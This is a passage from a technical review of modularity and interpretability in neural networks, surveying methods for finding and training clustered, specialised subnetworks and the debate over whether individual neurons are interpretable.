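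| Network | Scores by neuron (style, content) | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base, a vision transformer | 1.10, 1.02 | 7.23, 2.56 | 16.08, 5.26 |
| VGG-19, a CNN | 1.36, 1.13 | 3.48, 1.62 | 9.90, 3.73 |
| ResNet-50, a CNN | 1.29, 1.04 | 1.15, 1.08 | 1.17, 1.17 |

Most of the other networks resembled Swin-Base and VGG-19, but the whole ResNet family showed hardly any separation at any level. Shuffling the labels for Swin-Base left all its scores close to 1, so the method didn't create the separation there either. Language models showed a similar pattern for grammar and meaning, which separated clearly after a rotation or linear map but weakly or not at all by neuron.

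The test for image and language models was retrieval, although the paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation. Retrieval shows that the two kinds of information lie in different directions, but it doesn't show that the network uses them separately. A direction can carry plenty of information that the network can do without, as the motion and colour directions did. Saha and colleagues list a behavioural test as a next step. One such test would be to remove the content part and check whether the network still judges textures correctly.

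### Directions chosen for sparse interactions

Masks and double dissociations both require the analyst to name the subtasks first. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find better units than neurons without doing so, and they drew a dependency map between the results. They look for directions in each layer that affect as few directions in the next layer as possible. The method works backwards from the last layer:

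1. Record a layer's activity over a dataset and find its principal components, the directions in which it varies most. Drop those that hardly vary and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. For every example, compute how a small change in each direction would alter each feature already found in the next layer. This gives a large table of gradients, the Jacobian.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to the table to find the directions with the most and least influence. Drop those with no influence and scale the others by their importance.
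4. Draw an edge from feature j to feature i with a strength based on integrated gradients. To combine examples, take the root mean square, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel out.

Standard community detection then groups the features into modules. Bushnaq and colleagues use a version of the modularity score Q that considers only pairs of features in adjacent layers. The ordinary score also includes pairs that cannot be connected, which distorts it.

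Sparse interactions make a map simpler, but they don't guarantee that its nodes match meaningful jobs. The toy network from the earlier sections, with weights of 0.9 within each half and 0.1 between the halves, is an example. If its four inputs vary independently and equally, the method keeps two directions in each layer, the total of A and B and the difference between them. It drops the other two because they have no effect on the next layer. Each remaining direction affects only its counterpart in the next layer, so the map has two chains with no links between them. This is simpler than the original division into A and B, where 10% of the weight crosses between the halves. But neither chain corresponds to A or B, so a reader would need both chains to explain what A3 does.

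Bushnaq and colleagues got mixed results when they compared their features with plain principal components in four networks. In a small transformer trained on modular addition and an MLP trained on CIFAR-10, the new features were more relevant to the computation, and in the MLP they also interacted more sparsely. The new features were about as easy to interpret as principal components. In two language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small, interactions were sparser in some cases but still dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. They concluded that the method in its 2024 form isn't applicable to large language models.

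The method also assumes that a layer has no more features than neurons. In 2024, many researchers believed that networks represent more features than they have neurons, an idea called superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the simpler assumption deliberately, and their results on language models don't establish whether that assumption or another step was at fault.

### The case for neurons

Bushnaq and colleagues took it as established that neurons are the wrong units, because so many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a significant barrier to the original attempt to reverse-engineer InceptionV1. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on that attempt, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence.

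His explanation is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things. In an example that thezvi quotes, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron a random mixture. Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they also contained words with "pr".

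He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In the much older GPT-2 XL, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. His 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. Much of this increase may come from better tools and different criteria, and thezvi cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

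*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This result doesn't rule out one neuron contributing different concepts on different inputs.

Critics mostly dispute what counts as a single meaning. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda says that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata's best-known example, an InceptionV1 neuron, shows why this is hard to settle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the essay was revised on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with a V shape as the common feature. That could count as one meaning or two. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the opposite approach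 to Cammarata's and splits a neuron's responses into separate meanings, such as causation and the use of prepositions, so it will find more meanings than a method that looks for a common theme.

Cammarata counted poles rather than neurons. This also matters for clusters, because the positive and negative poles of one neuron can have different jobs, and a lesion removes both poles. If 90% of poles are clean, and whether one pole is clean is independent of whether the neuron's other pole is, then both poles are clean in about 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two jobs. This problem doesn't arise with ReLU neurons, which have no negative pole.

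### Whether the positions conflict

The two sides have mostly studied different networks, and different things within them:

| Work | Networks | Units | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hod and colleagues | MLPs and CNNs | Clusters of neurons | Lesions, artificial pictures |
| Csordás and colleagues | Feedforward networks, CNNs, LSTMs, transformers | Weights | Removing weights |
| Saha and colleagues | Small recurrent networks | Neurons and directions | Lesions |
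| Saha and colleagues | Image and language models | Neurons and directions | Retrieval |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | One MLP, three small transformers | Directions | Removing edges |
| Cammarata | InceptionV1 and language models | Neurons or their poles | Interpreting what neurons respond to |

The premise that neurons are generally unreadable motivated the Local Interaction Basis. If Cammarata's estimates hold up, that premise is wrong for the MLP neurons of large language models. His audit is preliminary, and the technical paper meant to support it had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

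Saha and colleagues' work conflicts with Cammarata's much less than the titles suggest. Saha and colleagues ask whether two functions use separate parts of a network, while Cammarata asks whether a single neuron has a describable meaning. A neuron that detects V shapes has a describable meaning, but it can help the network recognize both cats and cars, so removing it would harm both. Neurons in Hod and colleagues' clusters also respond to common features but serve many classes. Clusters can therefore fail to divide by task even when their neurons have describable meanings, and functions can be separate even when the neurons don't, as in the tanh networks.

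The studies also differ in the activity they examine. For language models, Saha and colleagues averaged a late layer's output over the words of a sentence, whereas Cammarata studied individual neurons, each with its own activation function. An activation function acts on one neuron at a time, which encourages the network to align separate jobs with individual neurons. Without one, rotating the axes may make little difference to the network, so there is less reason to expect single entries of the output to mean anything.

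Mixed neurons also don't prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including features that are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons. Saha and colleagues call this orthogonal modularity. A tanh network whose neurons all look mixed could therefore have no more features than neurons, and a rotation would be enough to separate the features.

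For MLPs and CNNs with ReLU, the evidence favours starting with neurons, because the clusters found there pass at least some tests of function and the softplus networks separate well by neuron. VGG-19 is a reason to look beyond neurons as well, since it uses ReLU but its neurons barely separate content from style, while a linear map separates them clearly. Lesioning the two parts that the map finds, and comparing the damage with that from lesioning the best two sets of neurons, would show whether the network also uses those parts separately.

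## Training networks so that their clusters interact less

The methods described so far look for clusters after training, so they can't reduce how much the clusters depend on one another. Another approach is to train the network so that connections between clusters carry less weight and an analyst can study each cluster more or less alone. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tried this on networks ranging from small image classifiers to language models in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*.

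### Rewarding weight inside clusters

The team's measure, C, applies to the weights between two adjacent layers, with the neurons on each side divided into k clusters. It is the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters:

C = (Σ W_ij² over pairs in the same cluster) / (Σ W_ij² over all pairs).

If the clusters are equal in size and have nothing to do with the weights, C is about 1/k.

In the toy network from the earlier sections, with weights of 0.9 within each half and 0.1 between the halves, C is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. Without squaring, the share would be 0.9, so squaring makes the halves look more separate than they are. But squaring also stops weights of opposite sign from cancelling, and it makes training reduce large weights between clusters most strongly.

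Ordinary training produces low values of C. When Golechha and colleagues divided a layer of a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 into two clusters, C was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. In the language model Pythia-70m, it was 0.60 with two clusters and 0.24 with four, slightly below chance. The clustering algorithm may partly explain these low values. As printed, it clusters the neurons on the two sides of the weight matrix separately and has no step for matching the two sets of clusters, so cluster 1 on one side might correspond to cluster 3 on the other.

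To raise C, the team added it to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − λC,

where λ sets how much C counts. The procedure is simple:

1. Train normally for a while. This turned out to make no difference, so the team usually skipped it.
2. Assign the neurons to clusters of equal size, usually four, by cutting each layer into consecutive blocks.
3. Train on the combined loss.

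The neurons in a layer of an untrained network are interchangeable, so the clusters can be chosen arbitrarily, and training then fits the network to them. Clusters found by an algorithm gave a slightly higher C at the start, but the advantage disappeared during training.

Training on the combined loss raised C a great deal. After two passes of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, Pythia-70m reached a C of 0.983 with two clusters, 0.966 with four and 0.946 with eight. Because C uses squared weights, a high value can still leave much of the absolute weight crossing between clusters. If all weights inside clusters had one size and all crossing weights another, about 25% of the absolute weight would cross between clusters in the four-cluster case and 39% in the eight-cluster case.

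Training this way seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. A one-layer transformer still solved modular addition completely when C was close to 1 throughout the network. Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance did not suffer in the models they tested, although their modular version of the language model Gemma did worse on chemistry questions than the ordinary one. Rossigneux and Haroun later retested the method on a larger CNN in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026). The CNN scored 57.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 58.8% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, it scored 49.0%, compared with 47.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

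### Smaller circuits, but no more specialisation

Golechha and colleagues then tested whether the clustered networks were easier to analyse. For each CIFAR-10 class, they repeatedly removed connections that didn't contribute to recognising it and counted the parameters in the circuit that remained. The ordinary CNN's circuits had on average 61.25% more parameters than the clustered one's. Results on MNIST were similar.

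This is only partly because the added term had already removed the crossing weights. The rest of the network must have changed too, since those weights make up only 1.1% of the CNN's parameters (3,072 of 271,424, with four clusters in two layers of 64 neurons). The paper gives 1,024 crossing weights, which is actually the number inside clusters, but its argument still holds.

The team lesioned the network in two ways to test what the clusters did. They switched off all clusters but one to see whether the remaining cluster was sufficient for recognising a class, and switched off a single cluster to see whether it was necessary. One cluster in the CIFAR-10 network was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another was sufficient for recognising ships and also helped with aeroplanes and birds.

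This apparent division of labour also occurred in the ordinary network, where arbitrary blocks of neurons specialised in classes just as much. In Gemma, the clusters hardly specialised in categories of chemistry questions, whether or not the team had trained the model to be modular. The results for GPT-2 are less useful because the main text and the appendix contain opposite interpretations of the same chart.

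One reason may be that the loss term acts on each weight matrix separately. In the CIFAR-10 network, Golechha and colleagues clustered only the connections between two late layers. Each of the four clusters still received input derived from the whole picture and could contribute to every class. Cutting the links between clusters left four parallel channels, but the loss did not require the channels to do different things. The researchers note that the method could extend over several layers if the clusters on the output side of one matrix matched those on the input side of the next. They also suspect that their clusters may be the wrong size for the subtasks.

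### Clusters from the start

In 2021, Filan and colleagues tried two other ways of promoting clusters. One changes only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and multiplied those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. These factors keep the average weight the same but raise the share of total weight inside clusters from 10% to 46%.

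Their other method penalises eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. In the toy network, the second-smallest eigenvalue was 0.2, and it would fall to 0 if no connections joined the halves. In general, the lower the k-th smallest eigenvalue, the more easily the graph divides into k clusters. An eigenvalue changes smoothly with the weights, so training can reduce it. Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues for small MLPs trained on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

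| Network | Pruned | Weight crossing, trained | Weight crossing, shuffled | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MLP | No | 83.5% | 84.7% | 98.0% |
| Standard MLP | Yes | 74.0% | 76.5% | 98.4% |
| With clustered start | No | 72.7% | 83.9% | 97.9% |
| With clustered start | Yes | 47.9% | 76.7% | 98.3% |
| Small MLP | No | 83.5% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Small MLP | Yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 93.4% |
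| With eigenvalue penalty | No | 74.4% | 67.8% | 95.9% |
| With eigenvalue penalty | Yes | 45.9% | 52.6% | 89.6% |

The clustered initialisation worked well in MLPs. After pruning, its crossing weight was almost 29 points below that of the shuffles, and accuracy hardly changed. The eigenvalue penalty had a smaller effect. Before pruning, it lowered the crossing weight, but the shuffled networks had even less, so the improvement came from the distribution of weight sizes and not from their arrangement. After pruning, seven of ten penalised networks had less crossing weight than all 50 of their shuffles, compared with four of ten without the penalty. Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but error in the pruned networks rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

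The clustered start largely failed in CNNs. After pruning, the small CNN trained on MNIST had 84.6% of its weight crossing between clusters, slightly more than shuffled versions of the network. But the team had used a weaker starting bias for CNNs, with only 28% of the weight inside clusters, so the results don't allow a fair comparison between architectures. The team also didn't test whether any of the clusters produced in these ways had different functions.

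### Making long connections expensive

Unlike the two previous methods, *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) gives each neuron a location in a geometric space. It penalises long connections because, in a brain, they use more energy and space than short ones. The penalty for each connection is its length times its absolute weight, so a weight of 0.5 over a distance of 2 gets the same penalty as a weight of 1 over a distance of 1. The total penalty is lower when neurons that work together are close together, so clusters should become visible in a drawing of the network.

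Training by small steps can get stuck, because a network that already works may have strong connections between distant neurons. The method therefore also swaps neurons. Suppose the four neurons in each of the first two layers of the toy network stand in a row in the order A, B, A, B, one unit apart. Counting only sideways distance, the penalty for the connections between the two layers is 8.4. Swapping the middle two neurons in both layers, along with all their weights, gives the order A, A, B, B and lowers the penalty to 5.2. The network still computes the same function, but small changes to the weights would never have produced this arrangement.

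*Growing Brains* (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks and describes anatomical and functional modules as emerging together. But the effect of distance is hard to isolate. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the method as combining an L1 penalty, the distance penalty and swapping, and an L1 penalty can promote specialised parts by itself. Swapping also takes a lot of computation because each round tests many possible positions, so Liu, Gan and Tegmark's method does it only occasionally during training.

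### Noise that grows with activity

The methods so far act on weights alone. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, discussed earlier as a possible explanation for the effect of dropout, also takes activity into account. Its main test used an MLP with four inputs and four outputs, in which each output was a different function of one input. Without noise, the networks mixed the four signals in their early layers and unmixed them later.

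Noise that grew with a neuron's activation h, with variance proportional to |h| or h², separated the signals, and the connections in each layer formed four groups, one per signal. Noise of constant size did not separate the signals.

A penalty without noise had the same effect. It sums W²h² over all connections, where W is the connection's weight and h is the activation of the neuron sending the signal. Without the activations, this is the ordinary L2 penalty, which doesn't favour keeping the signals apart because mixing them needn't raise it. Penalising activations alone also separated the signals, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. The combined penalty avoids this because it hardly affects a neuron with weak outgoing weights. The effect was much weaker with tanh and sigmoid, activation functions that level off. Dropout at a rate of 5% also produced modular connections.

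In tasks that required some mixing, clusters depended on one another only where the mixing was needed. When the task combined two of the inputs before applying the four functions, the first layer had three groups, one of them shared by those two inputs, and later layers had four. When the task combined two of the functions' results at the end, only the last layer mixed them.

The method needs a lot of data, because to learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs enough training examples that differ in that input, in every region of the input space. The team estimates that the number of examples grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of independent signals and m is the number of examples needed for one signal. If m is 10, four signals take about 40,000 examples and eight take about 800 million. Their experiments confirmed the exponential growth.

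Given enough data, networks trained with the penalty were more robust than L2-trained ones to noise added during testing. In a mixed network, an output may depend on irrelevant inputs in ways that normally cancel out, and noise disrupts the cancellation. But the team derived the penalty from the damage this kind of noise does, so some robustness would be expected even without modules.

The results on generalisation come from a different kind of network, with modules built in before training. One task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in two opposite quadrants. A fully connected network did not get the other two quadrants right. A network with a separate module for each input usually did, although in about two or three runs in 20 it learned a different function that fitted the training quadrants but was wrong elsewhere. These experiments don't show that modules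 produced by the penalty bring the same benefit.

### Subnetworks that work in new combinations

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the small sets of weights that an L1 penalty produced for each of their five arithmetic rules could be reused. These sets specialised gradually. With a moderate penalty, the median specialisation score in the last block of hidden-layer weights rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.88 after 5,000. A penalty on the square root of the weights, which favours zeros even more strongly than L1, also produced compact, specialised sets.

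The team then recombined these sets to compute a(a + b), one of the five rules. In one arrangement, the weights for addition computed a + b, and the weights for multiplication multiplied the result by a. In the other, the sets for a² and ab ran in parallel, and the set for addition added their results. With a moderate or strong L1 penalty, both arrangements matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on this rule without retraining.

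This is stronger evidence of separate functions than a low share of crossing weight, because the parts still worked outside their original setting. However, the experimenters connected the parts artificially, by rounding each part's output to zeros and ones and feeding it back in through the network's ordinary input. The parts also worked in new combinations without a sparsity penalty, although they were then much larger.

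### When separation leads to specialisation

Shi and colleagues gave their networks five tasks with separate outputs, which made specialisation likely. Béna and Goodman examined more systematically when specialisation occurs. In their networks, described earlier, each of two 25-neuron blocks received one handwritten digit. The network had to identify one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each block therefore needed only one bit of information from the other block, which was whether the other block's digit was odd or even.

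If a fraction p of the possible links between the blocks exists, the modularity score is Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)). At p = 0.1, where the blocks specialised only weakly, Q is 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.5. A tenth of the possible links is about 62 in each direction, far more than are needed to carry one bit. With equal weights, C would be 0.91, so C can also be high when specialisation is weak.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways: how well a small classifier could read each digit from each block, how much silencing a block harmed the recognition of each digit, and how a block's activity varied when one digit stayed fixed and the other changed. All three gave similar results. The researchers then varied the task and the network to see what made the blocks specialise:

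- **Separable inputs.** The more often the two digits were the same, the less the blocks specialised, because either digit then reveals a lot about the other. Specialisation was stronger when the two blocks saw letters from different parts of the alphabet.
- **Access to the input.** Blocks that saw only their own digit specialised much more than blocks that both saw the whole input. With separate inputs, the number of links between the blocks mattered most.
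- **Limited capacity.** With shared inputs, the size of the blocks mattered most. They specialised when neither was large enough to recognise both digits by itself.
- **The output.** A shared output layer increased specialisation, and so did a bottleneck of five neurons before it. When each block had its own output and the more confident one decided, a single block often took over the decisions and learned both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, but one their measures miss.

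Specialisation could also change from one time step to the next. In networks with many links between the blocks, it dropped as soon as the blocks began to communicate. If the pictures were noisy, so that each step brought new information, it continued to fall.

The clusterability loss did not produce specialised clusters in the CIFAR-10 network, where every cluster had access to the whole picture. This is consistent with Béna and Goodman's finding of much less specialisation when inputs are shared than when they are separate.

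*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) constrains information instead of weights, training recurrent networks to minimize the mutual information between two groups of neurons. The groups came to do different jobs before their connections separated. Without this constraint, the neurons mixed two memory channels even though the channels were independent, so a separable task was not enough to produce specialization.

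### Modules that compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun's method divides a layer into modules that compete to respond to each picture. It measures the strength of each module's response as the square root of the sum of its squared activations, then keeps only the strongest module on and sets the others to zero. Two additional terms in the loss, neither of which uses class labels, encourage a clear winner for each picture and equal use of the modules over many pictures.

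This limits how much of the layer each picture can use, which the clusterability loss does not do. With four modules, each picture gets only about a quarter of the layer, so no module can depend on the others. The table compares three ways of training the same CNN on the ImageNet subset, with four modules in the second of its three hidden fully connected layers. The information score is the number of bits, at most two, that knowing which module is most active gives about the class. The lesion results come from single runs in which the third layer was also modular.

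| | Ordinary training | Clusterability loss | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Information about the class (bits) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Lesion: loss on the module's own classes (points) | 32.2 | 37.4 | 22.4 |
| Lesion: loss on other classes (points) | 21.6 | 15.5 | 11.4 |
| Classes belonging to the largest module | 39 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

Here a class belongs to the module that responds most strongly to the largest number of its pictures. The information score confirms that the clusterability loss adds almost no specialisation, while competition adds a great deal. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, also shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. But the two extra terms directly reward clear and varied choices of module, which makes a high information score easier to achieve.

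The lesion results are less favourable to competition. Removing a module hurt its own classes more than others by 11.0 points with competition, 10.6 with ordinary training and 21.9 with the clusterability loss, although with that loss one module held most of the classes. In the third layer, the difference was largest with competition, at 18.2 points, against 13.9 with the clusterability loss and 6.8 with ordinary training. Competition clearly spreads the classes more evenly over the modules, but the evidence that the network relies on each module for its own classes is mixed.

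Competition also makes modules less able to work together. With modules in both layers, accuracy was 59.4% when only the winners were active and 36.2% when all were. Accuracy also fell sharply when all modules were active during training but only the winner was active during testing. A network can therefore have modules that respond to different classes and still need all of them active at once.

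In a competitive network, the dependency map for each picture is a single path, because the winner in one layer gets all its input from the winner in the layer before. Rossigneux and Haroun traced the classes through four modules in one layer and eight in the next. Comparing the paths only by eye, they found them much the same whether each module in the first layer could feed all eight modules in the next or only two.
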